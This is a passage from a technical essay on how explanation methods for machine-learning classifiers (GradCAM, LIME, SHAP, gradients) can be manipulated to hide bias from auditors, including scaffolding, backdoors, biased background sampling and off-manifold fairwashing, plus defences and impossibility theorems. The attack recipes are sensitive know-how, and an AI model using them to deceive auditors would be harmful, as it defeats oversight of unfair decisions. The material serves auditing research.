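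SmoothGrad seemed harder to fool. VGG19 lost around 10 points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true class is among the network's five best guesses) before its SmoothGrad maps looked convincingly wrong. Heo and colleagues suggest that this is because SmoothGrad averages over many nearby points. However, their attack targeted plain gradients, and a provider who included SmoothGrad in the loss might fool it with a smaller drop in accuracy.

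Fine-tuning could also have changed which parts of the image the network relies on, in which case the new maps would be accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this with a kind of test that most input attacks lacked. They disturbed an image's pixels, starting with those with the highest attribution scores, and recorded how far the prediction score fell. An accurate map should produce a steep fall. They ran the test on the original DenseNet121 and on a version whose GradCAM maps had been altered by top-k fooling.

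Disturbing pixels in the original map's order lowered the two networks' scores along almost identical curves. Disturbing them in the fooled map's order lowered both networks' scores less than disturbing pixels at random. The altered network therefore still relied on much the same pixels as before, although its new map ranked other pixels higher.

This is good evidence that the map is false, although it covers one network, one attack and one method, and an average curve can hide exceptions. The disturbed images are unrealistic, but this matters less than usual here because both networks responded to them in the same way.

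A provider can also plant an explanation-aware backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a small trigger pattern appears in the input. Noppel trained a small image classifier to produce a square as its GradCAM map whenever a 4-by-4-pixel patch was present. Accuracy on clean images fell from 91.9% to 91.6%. The full-disguise attack in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses the trigger to change the prediction but keeps the map as it would be without the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would see nothing unusual on ordinary files.

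### A detector for the explainer's queries

Many of the artificial inputs on which LIME and SHAP query a model look nothing like real ones. LIME's noise can give a yes-or-no field a fractional value. SHAP can combine one person's age with another person's criminal record. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that exploits this:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

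Slack and colleagues combined a biased model $f$, which makes the decisions about real people, with an innocuous model $\psi$, which produces the outputs for the explainer's queries. To switch between them, they made perturbed copies of the real records and trained a random forest to tell copies from originals. They call the result a scaffolding around the biased model.

The experiments used an $f$ that was as biased as possible. On COMPAS, a dataset of about 6,000 criminal defendants in Florida, $f$ predicted reoffending from race alone. It also used race alone on data about crime in nearly 2,000 US communities, and gender alone on 1,000 German credit applications. $\psi$ relied on an invented feature unrelated to race for the first two datasets, and on the loan rate as a share of income for the credit data.

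Against LIME, the attack moved the top score from race to the invented feature for every test record in the COMPAS and communities data, and from gender to the loan rate for 91% of the credit records. In one COMPAS example, the score for race went from −0.42 to 0 and the invented feature received 0.42. The model's decisions on real test records did not change.

The attack on SHAP was less consistent, displacing the sensitive feature from the top for 84% to 100% of test records, depending on the dataset. When $\psi$ used two invented features instead of one, the figures for COMPAS and the communities data fell to 67% and 71%. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, which tends to spread the scores over several features.

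The SHAP version also changed many decisions. It agreed with the biased model $f$ on 91% of COMPAS records, 80% of credit records and only 75% of the communities. The combined model can differ from $f$ on a real record only if the detector misclassifies that record as artificial. A quarter of the communities therefore received a decision from the wrong model, so calling this attack prediction-preserving overstates how well it kept the original decisions.

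Slack and colleagues varied the detector's accuracy, which they measured with the F1 score. This score combines missed detections and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The attack on LIME worked very well once F1 passed about 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to have an effect at about 0.45 but needed a very accurate detector to hide race completely. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so an auditor who uses a second explainer can catch a provider who has prepared for only one.

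Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, removed that safeguard by combining detectors for LIME and SHAP. They tested the attack on phishing, malware, network-intrusion and fraudulent-shop data, with four types of model. Their biased models were ordinary classifiers that used a "protected" feature along with many others, which is more realistic than a model that uses only race. The attack worked in every combination, and the models' accuracy stayed close to the original's. It succeeded even on the intrusion data, where the detector flagged roughly 9% of genuine test records as artificial.

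They also retested Makrut, an attack that fine-tunes a model against LIME. Makrut is designed to keep each predicted class but change the probabilities behind it, because LIME fits its linear model to those probabilities. In the intrusion data, the protected feature fell from first place to third, and its average score fell from 0.35 to 0.14. The model's F1 score also fell noticeably, from 82.1 to 76.9, but it hardly changed on the other datasets.

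Noppel classifies scaffolding as a manipulation of the whole system because it adds a detector and a second model around the first. An auditor who can read the code would find these parts, but one who can only submit queries sees $e$ as a single function, like any other model.

### Choosing the comparison records

A provider can also bias a SHAP audit without altering the model. SHAP compares the people whose outcomes it explains with a background set of other people. In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022), the company under audit chooses the background set.

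In their scenario, an auditor has found that a model favours men and wants to know how much of the gap comes from the model's direct use of gender. SHAP can divide the gap among the features. If $\phi_i(f,x,z)$ is feature $i$'s share of the difference between a woman $x$ and a man $z$, the feature's overall share is

$$\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{x,z}\big[\phi_i(f,x,z)\big],\qquad \sum_i\Phi_i=\mathbb{E}_x[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_z[f(z)]$$

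A large share for gender would stop the company from using the model. For privacy reasons, the company gives the auditor only a sample of each group, and the auditor computes the shares from those samples.

The company draws the women at random. It computes what each man in its files would contribute to gender's share and gives more weight to men whose contribution is small. If one man would contribute −0.5 and another −0.1, the average is −0.3 with equal weights but −0.14 with weights of 10% and 90%. The algorithm searches for weights that shrink gender's share, with a penalty for changing the distribution of the model's scores among the men.

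The trick works only if gender interacts with other features in the model. If the score is a plain sum with a separate term for gender, every man contributes the same amount to the average, so choosing different men cannot change it.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks on neural networks and tree-based models, using samples of 200 records. The median attack cut the sensitive feature's share by about 90% on the COMPAS and bank-marketing datasets, and by about half on the census-income and communities datasets.

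The auditor in the experiment knew the model's scores for everyone in both groups and used two statistical tests to check whether the samples matched. The tests consistently failed to catch the fraud. But the attack algorithm runs these same tests and keeps only weights that trigger them less than 10% of the time, so it was designed to pass them. The tests also compare only the model's scores. An auditor with access to the other features could look for an odd mix of ages or jobs. An auditor who draws the background sample independently leaves no opportunity to manipulate it.

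Mia and Pritom had mixed results with this attack. They report distorted charts on all four datasets, but with two of the four SHAP variants they tried, the protected feature's importance stayed about the same while the importance of other features changed. In their main example, the protected feature's importance fell by "200%", meaning it changed sign but kept its size, so the chart is wrong but doesn't hide the feature.

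### Why the provider has so much room

Fine-tuning and scaffolding both rely on a model having freedom away from realistic inputs. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, show how much freedom there is. Suppose the real data lies on a smooth surface $S$ with $d$ dimensions inside a space of $D$ features. The provider adds a function $u$ that is zero everywhere on $S$:

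$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+u(x),\qquad u(x)=0 \text{ for all } x\in S$$

The two models then give every realistic input exactly the same output. Because $u=0$ everywhere on $S$, the slope of $u$ is zero in directions along $S$. The provider can freely choose its slope in directions that leave $S$.

For flat data the construction takes one line. If every real record satisfies $n_i^{T}x=b_i$ for each of $D-d$ directions $n_i$, the provider can use

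$$u(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{D-d}\lambda_i\,(n_i^{T}x-b_i),\qquad \nabla\tilde f(x)=\nabla f(x)+\sum_{i=1}^{D-d}\lambda_i n_i$$

with any numbers $\lambda_i$. For curved data, the provider can straighten a small patch of $S$ with a change of coordinates and build a local $u$ in the same way. Smooth weights $\psi_p$ that add up to 1 then blend the patches together. The product rule gives $\nabla(\psi_p u_p)=u_p\nabla\psi_p+\psi_p\nabla u_p$. Because $u_p$ is zero on $S$, the first term vanishes and the blended function keeps the chosen slopes.

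Anders and colleagues conclude that the provider can match any target map with a mean squared error of at most $d/D$ when scores are scaled between −0.5 and 0.5. They used 30 dimensions to approximate the manifold of FashionMNIST, a set of 784-pixel clothing pictures, so $d/D$ would be 30/784, or about 0.04.

That bound holds in coordinates that follow the manifold, which individual pixels generally don't. If a set of images differed only in overall brightness, the sum of the pixel scores would measure how the output responds to brightness, so no choice of $u$ could turn a map of equal positive scores into one of equal negative scores. The provider can change the explanation a great deal, but calling the possible explanations "arbitrary" is a slight overstatement.

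In their credit example, a bank scores applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, so $0.4\,x_{\text{income}}-x_{\text{taxes}}$ is zero for every real applicant. Adding 1,000 times that quantity to the score changes no decision, but it changes the gradient from $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ to $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$. Gender's share of the gradient's total absolute value falls from 90% to less than 0.1%.

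An auditor might wonder why paying tax counts so heavily against an applicant. Adding up related features before reading the chart, as the Wells Fargo procedure for adverse action notices does, would also help. If each contribution is a weight multiplied by its feature's value, the huge contributions of income and taxes cancel when added, leaving 0.1 times income and making gender prominent again.

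The theorem guarantees that a suitable function exists but leaves open whether a given network can learn it. To test that, Anders and colleagues trained image classifiers to match an original network's outputs while producing explanation maps that showed the number 42 for every picture. The resulting maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match. A single altered network produced misleading maps for plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

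Accuracy fell by at most about a quarter of a percentage point on two datasets of small grey images. On the colour images of CIFAR-10, it fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points, more than the "0.2 percent" in the paper's summary. The outputs therefore agreed closely but not exactly, whereas the theorem's construction would require exact agreement.

### Projecting the map onto realistic directions

The theorem also suggests a defence. If the provider can change the gradient only in directions that leave the manifold, the auditor can discard those directions. Let $P$ be the projection onto the tangent space at $x$, which is the set of directions that stay on the manifold for a very small step. Any two models that agree on the manifold satisfy

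$$P\,\nabla f(x)=P\,\nabla\tilde f(x)$$

In the bank example, projection turns both gradients into about $(0.90,\,0.09,\,0.03)$. Gender gets 88% of the total, and the manipulation has achieved nothing.

For real datasets, the auditor has to estimate the tangent space. On the small grey images, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each picture's nearest neighbours in the training set. CIFAR-10 pictures are too far apart for this, because a picture's nearest neighbour can show something quite different. Instead, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, for each class. They then worked out which directions in image space the reconstruction could move in. That took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors, for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. They say the same task for ImageNet would take a lot of computation and be challenging.

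They also trained networks to manipulate the projected maps directly. On FashionMNIST, the projected maps moved much less towards the target than ordinary maps did, even when the map was given more weight in the loss. Some movement is possible because the estimated tangent space is imperfect and the altered network doesn't match the original exactly. The equation above gives no guarantee when either error is present.

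### What projection removes

The defence has another cost, which a better estimate of the manifold would not reduce. Take again Sarpong and Commey's case of two features that are equal in every real record, here a neighbourhood score $x_1$ and income $x_2$. Model A scores an applicant $2x_1$, and model B scores the same applicant $2x_2$. The provider can turn A into B by adding a function that is zero on all real data:

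$$2x_1+2(x_2-x_1)=2x_2$$

No real score changes, but the gradient goes from $(2,0)$ to $(0,2)$.

The real records lie on the line $x_1=x_2$, whose direction is $(1,1)$, so the projection is

$$P=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}=P\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both models now get the map $(1,1)$. The provider gains nothing by switching from A to B, but the auditor can no longer tell which feature the model uses, because the gradients of A and B differed only in the discarded direction.

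An auditor can distinguish model A from model B by submitting the invented record $(1,0)$, which A scores 2 and B scores 0. No real applicant has this record, so the test works only if the auditor can submit artificial queries and trust the answers.

SHAP users face the same choice when deciding how to remove a feature. Interventional SHAP replaces the feature's value without adjusting the others, which creates records such as $(1,0)$. With an all-zero baseline, it gives the record $(1,1)$ attributions of $(2,0)$ under A and $(0,2)$ under B. Observational SHAP accounts for the correlations in the data. Since knowing $x_1$ also determines $x_2$, both models get attributions of $(1,1)$, provided their average output is zero.

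*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the interventional version "true to the model", because it credits only features the model uses, and the observational version "true to the data". *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. An auditor who wants to know whether a formula contains a forbidden variable needs the interventional version, but its artificial records also make Slack and colleagues' attack possible.

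### In what sense the maps deceive

Model B's map $(0,2)$ accurately describes model B, which uses $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$. If the law forbids a lender to use the neighbourhood score in its formula, a provider who switches from A to B has arguably complied. If the law instead governs how the lender treats applicants, the switch is a sham, because every applicant gets the same score as before. The data cannot show which of two identical features "really" drove a decision, so whether this change is deceptive depends on what the auditor wanted to know.

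The bank's gender example is different because the data include men and women with the same income. Their scores differ by 1.8 under both the original and the altered model. Each number in the altered gradient is correct, but the chart obscures this effect on real people because it shows two very large attributions that cancel out.

Slack and colleagues' model is also deceptive in this stronger sense. It ignores race on most of LIME's artificial records, so LIME describes those answers correctly. But it is a mistake to assume that they show how the model treats the defendant in the real record, where race alone determines the outcome. In Laberge and colleagues' attack, the deception comes from the company, which falsely claims to have chosen the records at random. The model's behaviour is not false, and the arithmetic is correct for the records supplied.

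Heo and colleagues' DenseNet121 is the clearest case of a false map, since disturbing the pixels showed that the network still relied on the ones it had used before the manipulation. The same training method can also mislead an honest developer. Some developers add a loss term that rewards a network for maps resembling a human-drawn guide, for example by highlighting the animal instead of the background. Noppel notes that this closely resembles an attack, and asks whether such networks stop relying on the background or only learn to produce maps that look as if they had. Replacing the backgrounds and checking whether the predictions change would help answer this.

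## Theorems on which kinds of stability and sensitivity can coexist

Fine-tuning and scaffolding both change a model in ways that barely affect its outputs on realistic data. No attribution method can both resist such a change and reveal it. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of realistic inputs, and let $f$ and $f'$ be two models with the same output everywhere on $\mathcal{M}$. If a method gives the two models the same attribution at an input, it doesn't reveal the change there, and if it gives them different attributions, it doesn't resist the change.

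Suppose $f$ and $f'$ give the same outputs on the realistic data $\mathcal{M}$. If their attributions are also the same, a provider gains nothing by replacing $f$ with $f'$, but the auditor can't detect the replacement from the attributions. If the attributions differ, the auditor can detect it, but a provider who prefers those of $f'$ can deploy it without changing any output on $\mathcal{M}$. A method that depends only on outputs over $\mathcal{M}$ always gives both models the same attributions, so it has perfect model-change stability but can't distinguish any two models that agree on $\mathcal{M}$. Projecting gradients onto realistic directions is one such method.

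This argument is elementary logic and applies to one pair of models at a time, so a method could in principle ignore some output-preserving changes and react to others. An auditor might want a method that ignores the huge multiple of "0.4 times income minus taxes" that the bank added to its score, but reacts when a lender switches from income to a neighbourhood score. Both changes add a function that is zero for every real applicant, so they are mathematically alike. To treat them differently, the auditor needs outside knowledge, such as which features the law forbids.

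The argument also covers only models that agree exactly on $\mathcal{M}$. Models that rely on different features usually disagree about some real applicants, so even a method that depends only on outputs for realistic applicants may distinguish them. Which inputs are realistic can also change. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that a simplified model offered as an explanation can match the original closely on the training data and still hide errors in a region that the data rarely reaches. A modest shift towards that region exposes them. Similarly, income and neighbourhood may be perfectly correlated this year but not after a redevelopment, and two lenders' formulas that had always agreed would then start to treat people differently.

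An auditor can respond by giving up either property. If the auditor cares only about how today's applicants are treated, they can give up sensitivity to differences that never affect those applicants. An auditor who needs to know what the formula contains has to give up model-change stability and accept that the provider may have chosen the formula because of the map it produces.

None of this restricts input stability, which compares a model with itself. A linear model has the same map at every input, and two linear models can still have different maps. Nearly the same is true of gently curved models. If a model's gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its map moves by at most $Lr$ within a distance $r$, as Yeh and colleagues note. So if two such models have maps that are $g$ apart at $x$, their maps stay at least $g-2Lr$ apart at any inputs within $r$ of $x$. With $L=0.1$,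 $r=0.5$ and the maps $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, each map moves by at most 0.05 and the two remain at least 1.3 apart.

### SHAP on realistic and artificial records

The choice between the two versions of SHAP is a choice between these properties. They differ in the value $v(S)$ that they give to a set of features $S$:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

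Here $X$ is a random real record and $\bar S$ contains the features outside $S$. The observational version averages the model's output over real records that match the applicant on $S$. Two models that agree on $\mathcal{M}$ therefore have the same $v_{\text{obs}}$ for every $S$, and so the same attributions. The interventional version can still give them different attributions, because its artificial records combine $x_S$ with values from unrelated people.

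Most correlated features aren't perfect copies of each other, so the conflict is usually a matter of degree. If the two features in the earlier models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, interventional SHAP still gives $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ at the record $(1,1)$. Observational SHAP gives $(2-\rho,\,\rho)$ and $(\rho,\,2-\rho)$. At a correlation of 0.9, the observational maps are $(1.1,\,0.9)$ and $(0.9,\,1.1)$, which differ by a tenth as much as the interventional maps.

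*True to the Model or True to the Data?* illustrates the choice with a linear model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. The model does not use body mass index, so interventional SHAP gives that feature no credit. Observational SHAP gives it some because it is correlated with the features the model does use. An auditor could use observational SHAP to find out whether a lender that removed race from its formula still depends on it through other features, although a simple correlation analysis might show that too. The same attributions would be misleading as evidence that the formula included race.

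Two further experiments differ on whether the interventional or the observational version of SHAP does better. In the first, researchers trained a default-risk model on peer-to-peer loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with the population average. Predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result is close to guaranteed, because the interventional score in a linear model is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the prediction falls when the feature is set to its average. In the second, the researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit over correlated genes that the fitted model had left out.

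The observational version is less exposed to scaffolding attacks, but it can still be manipulated. Adding body mass index to the list of features to explain lowered the relative importance of the others, although the model was the same. A provider who controls that list can therefore influence the attributions. The conditional averages must also be estimated, often by assuming normally distributed data, and a poor estimate can reintroduce unrealistic records.

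### Rankings that survive retraining

Attributions can also change when nobody is attacking anything. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens when a lender trains the same kind of model on the same data with a different random seed. They study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value $\varphi_j(f)$ of feature $j$ in model $f$, and they define three properties:

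- A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f)>\varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

No ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. The proof needs only two models $f$ and $f'$ that rank some pair of features in opposite orders. A complete ranking must choose an order, say $j$ above $k$, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. But $f'$ gives $k$ the higher score, so the ranking isn't faithful to $f'$.

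The researchers say the proof is deliberately simple. This definition of stability leaves little to prove, because a ranking that is the same for every model can't reflect differences between models. The explanation of how models with opposite rankings arise is more informative. If two features play symmetric roles in the data, swapping them in a trained model gives a model with the same expected error and the opposite ranking. A training procedure with no built-in preference is equally likely to produce either model, so two training runs rank the pair differently half the time.

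This theorem therefore concerns stability under retraining, which differs from model-change stability because retrained models have similar accuracy but need not make the same predictions. In the example of $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ with a correlation of 0.9, the two models' outputs typically differ by about 0.9, while each output has a spread of 2. "Faithful" also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, namely agreement with the scores that SHAP reports. A ranking can be faithful in this sense even if an attacker has distorted those scores.

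Caraker and colleagues add an estimate of how lopsided the scores become in gradient boosting, the family of methods that includes XGBoost. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. Whichever of two correlated features the first tree happens to use absorbs most of the signal they share, leaving the other with only the fraction $1-\rho^2$. The researchers assume that over $T$ trees the early feature is used for $T/(2-\rho^2)$ splits and the other for $(1-\rho^2)T/(2-\rho^2)$, and that importance is proportional to the number of splits. Dividing gives

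$$\frac{\varphi_{\text{early}}}{\varphi_{\text{other}}}=\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

which grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1. Their measurements of split counts in XGBoost look quite different:

| Trees | $\rho=0.5$ | $\rho=0.9$ | $\rho=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| One split per tree | 1.32 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Depth 3 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Depth 6 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2.03 |
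| Depth 10 | 2.25 | 2.49 | 2.62 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the formula is nearly five times too high for trees with one split and almost eight times too high for trees of depth 3. A single split captures only part of a feature's signal, at most $2/\pi$ or about 64% for normally distributed data. Replacing $\rho^2$ with about $0.6\rho^2$ to account for this makes the formula fit the one-split trees much better. Caraker and colleagues call the formula an order-of-magnitude prediction, but this overstates its accuracy for trees of depth 3, where the ratio hardly depends on the correlation. They verified their theorems in the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the ratio follows from the assumed split counts but not that real trees split that way.

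The ratio differs in other model families. It is infinite for Lasso, a linear method that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. In a random forest, where the trees are independent of one another, the ratio approaches 1 as the number of trees grows. This doesn't solve the problem for a complete ranking, which has to put one feature first however small the difference.

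In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68%. They consider this an underestimate because the survey had limited power to detect instability. They describe the result as a change in the most important feature in their introduction, but only as "attribution instability", a much looser term, in the abstract. The figure is good evidence that the problem is common, but not an estimate of the chance that a given chart has the wrong feature at the top.

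The "coin flip" in their summary likewise applies to features with equal effects. In their simulated data, correlated pairs changed order 16% to 19% of the time. In a lending simulation, 28% of the reasons for rejection changed between models at a correlation of 0.9, and none did at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7. It is unclear how different two effects must be before the order settles, because two of their experiments gave conflicting results. At a correlation of 0.9 and a coefficient difference of 0.2, the order flipped 48% of the time in one experiment and never in the other.

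Caraker and colleagues also prove that switching to conditional SHAP (the observational version) doesn't solve the problem when the two features have equal effects and symmetric causal roles. This fits the example above, where the observational scores at a correlation of 0.9 were close but still in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues didn't test this theorem in their experiments. They used the interventional mode of a popular SHAP package, which they acknowledge isn't an exact implementation of conditional SHAP.

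### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy that gives up completeness. They train many models with different seeds, average the importance scores, and report a tie when the gap between two features is no larger than chance variation would produce. For two exactly symmetric features, the averages converge to the same value. With 25 models, the flip rate in their simulated data fell from 16–19% to 3–4%.

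Twenty-five models aren't always enough to keep the order of two features stable. Keeping the flip rate below 5% takes about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the average gap between the two features and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that gap across models. In a breast-cancer dataset, the hardest pair had a gap of about 0.15 standard deviations, which calls for about 120 models, and its order flipped 29.8% of the time with 25.

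An average over retrained models describes a training procedure, whereas an auditor usually has to judge one deployed model. Suppose a lender trains Lasso models on income and debt-to-income ratio, and half of them keep only income while the other half keep only the ratio. The two features then tie in average importance. If the deployed model uses only income, a rejection notice that cites both features includes one that played no part in the decision. Caraker and colleagues recommend such a joint notice in their credit example and call it honest and compliant. That claim is doubtful under a rule that requires the notice to give the factors "actually considered or scored".

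The average is an even worse guide to a dishonest provider's model. If the provider has altered the deployed model to use a forbidden feature, honestly retrained models won't contain the alteration, so their average won't reveal it.

For the same reason, their theorem on fairness audits supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. They conclude that a SHAP audit of a single model is a coin flip when a proxy for a protected group is collinear with a harmless feature of similar importance. But the randomness comes from training. Once the lender has deployed a model, its exact SHAP values are fixed, and two auditors who examine it with the same settings get the same answer. If auditors examine two models trained from different seeds and reach different conclusions, both may be right, because one model may rely on the proxy more than the other.

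Caraker and colleagues distinguish explaining one model from explaining a population of models. For debugging a deployed model, they advise reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. An auditor of one model can therefore require faithfulness and completeness without requiring stability under retraining. Retrained models are still useful for comparison, since a deployed model whose attributions lie far outside the range of the retrained models' attributions deserves closer examination.

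### Where the output jumps

Input stability has impossibility results of its own, but they arise from particular models and particular uses of an explanation. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an index of how steady explanations are under ordinary disturbances. A constant explanation would do well on much of it, so for their impossibility theorem they add a condition they call local faithfulness. For some $c>0$ and all inputs $x'$ close enough to $x$,

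$$d\big(\Phi(f,x),\,\Phi(f,x')\big)\;\ge\;c\,|f(x)-f(x')|$$

where $d$ measures the difference between attributions. A big change in the output must therefore come with a noticeable change in the map.

Now suppose the output jumps at $x$, so that there are inputs arbitrarily close to $x$ whose output differs from the output at $x$ by at least $\eta$. Their attribution maps must then differ from the map at $x$ by at least $c\eta$. Stability requires this difference to shrink to zero as the inputs approach $x$, so the attribution can't be stable there.

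Tree-based credit models have such jumps. If a model adds 0.3 to the risk score of anyone who earns less than 30,000, two otherwise identical applicants who earn 29,999 and 30,001 can have risk scores that differ by 0.3. SHAP scores sum to the output minus the average output, so the two applicants' SHAP scores must differ by at least 0.3 in total. Most neural networks are continuous, so the theorem does not apply to them, but the inequality still does. If the output rises steeply within a distance $r$, max-sensitivity must be at least $c$ times the change in output.

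The gradient of a linear model fails local faithfulness for every $c$, even though it describes the model perfectly, because it is the same everywhere while the output changes from one input to the next. An auditor who uses gradients can therefore reject this definition of faithfulness and lose little.

For methods that do satisfy it, Sengupta and colleagues suggest either smoothing the model or relaxing the stability requirement, for example by measuring stability away from the jumps. Smoothing produces a different model from the one that made the decisions, so an auditor can only relax the requirement. Comparing only inputs that get the same prediction already partly relaxes it, leaving a conflict only at jumps that don't change the decision.

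### Directions that an applicant can follow

In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution recourse sensitive if it points a user, such as a rejected applicant, towards a change that would help enough whenever one is within reach. Formally, if some input within distance $\delta$ of the user's input $x$ gives an improvement of at least $\tau$, the attribution at $x$ must equal $\alpha(y-x)$ for some $\alpha>0$ and some such input $y$. They prove that for any reasonable way to measure improvement, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

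The function $f(x)=x^2$ shows why. Suppose an applicant can move $x$ by 2 in either direction and needs to raise $f(x)$ by at least 1. Moving left works when $(x-2)^2-x^2\ge1$, which means $x\le0.75$, and moving right works when $x\ge-0.75$. The attribution must therefore be negative below $-0.75$, where only moving left works, and positive above $0.75$, where only moving right works. A continuous attribution has to be zero somewhere in between, and there it gives the applicant no direction even though moving either way would work.

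SmoothGrad has this problem. Its attribution for $x^2$ is $2x$, which is continuous but equals zero at $x=0$, where the applicant most needs a direction. Fokkema and colleagues also tried an image example, in which a model accepts a photograph if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. For one rejected photograph, making the background darker would have helped, but LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all produced flat attribution maps.

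Some of their counterexamples are less damaging to the methods than they look. With $f(x)=e^{-x^2}$ and a baseline of zero, the integrated gradients score is $f(x)-1$, which is negative on both sides of zero. This score measures how far the feature has lowered the output compared with the baseline. People may well read it as an instruction to reduce the feature to lower the output, which would be wrong at a large positive $x$, where increasing $x$ lowers the output.

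This conflict concerns input stability, and requiring the same prediction doesn't remove it. Two applicants just left and right of zero have almost the same score but may need opposite advice. The size of the change that max-sensitivity measures between them depends on how attributions are scaled. The definition allows any positive $\alpha$, so an attribution can be $-0.001$ on the left and $0.001$ on the right, a change of only $0.002$. Yeh and colleagues scale every map to length one before measuring, which makes the change 2, the largest possible.

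Fokkema and colleagues identify several ways to avoid this conflict. If the region of acceptable inputs is convex, every applicant has a single nearest acceptable point, and the direction towards it changes continuously. Linear classifiers satisfy this condition, but most useful models don't. A more practical option is to report a set of directions, such as "go left or go right", which can change gradually even where a single direction would have to jump. An auditor who wants to know how a model works, rather than advise applicants, can drop the recourse requirement.

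Stability can also make this kind of advice more informative. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) studies counterfactual explanations, which show an applicant an altered version of their file that would have been approved. It proves that without any stability guarantee, the applicant learns nothing useful from such a file about a continuous model beyond its predictions, because the model could behave quite differently on an almost identical file.

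### How much smoothing costs

These results might suggest that every gain in input stability makes an explanation less accurate. Yeh and colleagues prove otherwise for infidelity, their measure of how badly an attribution predicts changes in output. They smooth an attribution by averaging it over nearby inputs $z$ with weights $k(x,z)$, which gives $\Phi_k$. Then

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi_k,f,x,r)\le\int \mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(\Phi,f,z,r)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

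The smoothed map is thus no more sensitive than the original map is on average in the neighbourhood, and it can be far less sensitive because changes in different directions partly cancel.

A second theorem concerns infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi_k,f,x)\le\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}\int\mathrm{INFD}(\Phi,f,z)\,k(x,z)\,dz$$

$C_1$ is small when a perturbation's effect on the model's output varies little between neighbouring inputs, compared with the errors of the neighbouring explanations. $C_2$ is at most 1 and is small when those errors cancel in the average. Smoothing is guaranteed not to raise infidelity above the neighbourhood average if $C_2\le1-2\sqrt{C_1}$. With $C_1=0.04$, for example, $C_2$ must be at most 0.6. The theorem's printed condition, $C_1\le1/\sqrt2$, is too weak, because the fraction is positive only when $C_1$ is below $1/4$.

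In their experiments on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, SmoothGrad never raised the average max-sensitivity or infidelity of the three methods they tried it on, but the gains were uneven. On ImageNet, the gradient's max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, while its infidelity only fell from 0.25 to 0.24. On CIFAR-10, its max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15. An auditor can't assume that the theorem's conditions hold for a new model, but can measure both quantities before and after smoothing.

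The result is compatible with Fokkema and colleagues' theorem because infidelity doesn't measure whether an attribution points in a useful direction. For $x^2$ at zero, if perturbations are equally likely to go left or right, the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity is zero, so the applicant gets no advice.

Low infidelity doesn't guarantee discriminative sensitivity either. Yeh and colleagues describe a function of two features $a$ and $b$ whose gradient alternates between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in narrow stripes. At $(20,\,11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, which suggests that $b$ doesn't matter. Yet raising $b$ to 15.9 increases the output to 18. The gradient averaged over a very large neighbourhood is about $(0.5,\,0.5)$, which correctly predicts that increase. If the change in $b$ is small enough to stay within the stripe, the raw gradient predicts its effect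 correctly and the averaged gradient doesn't.

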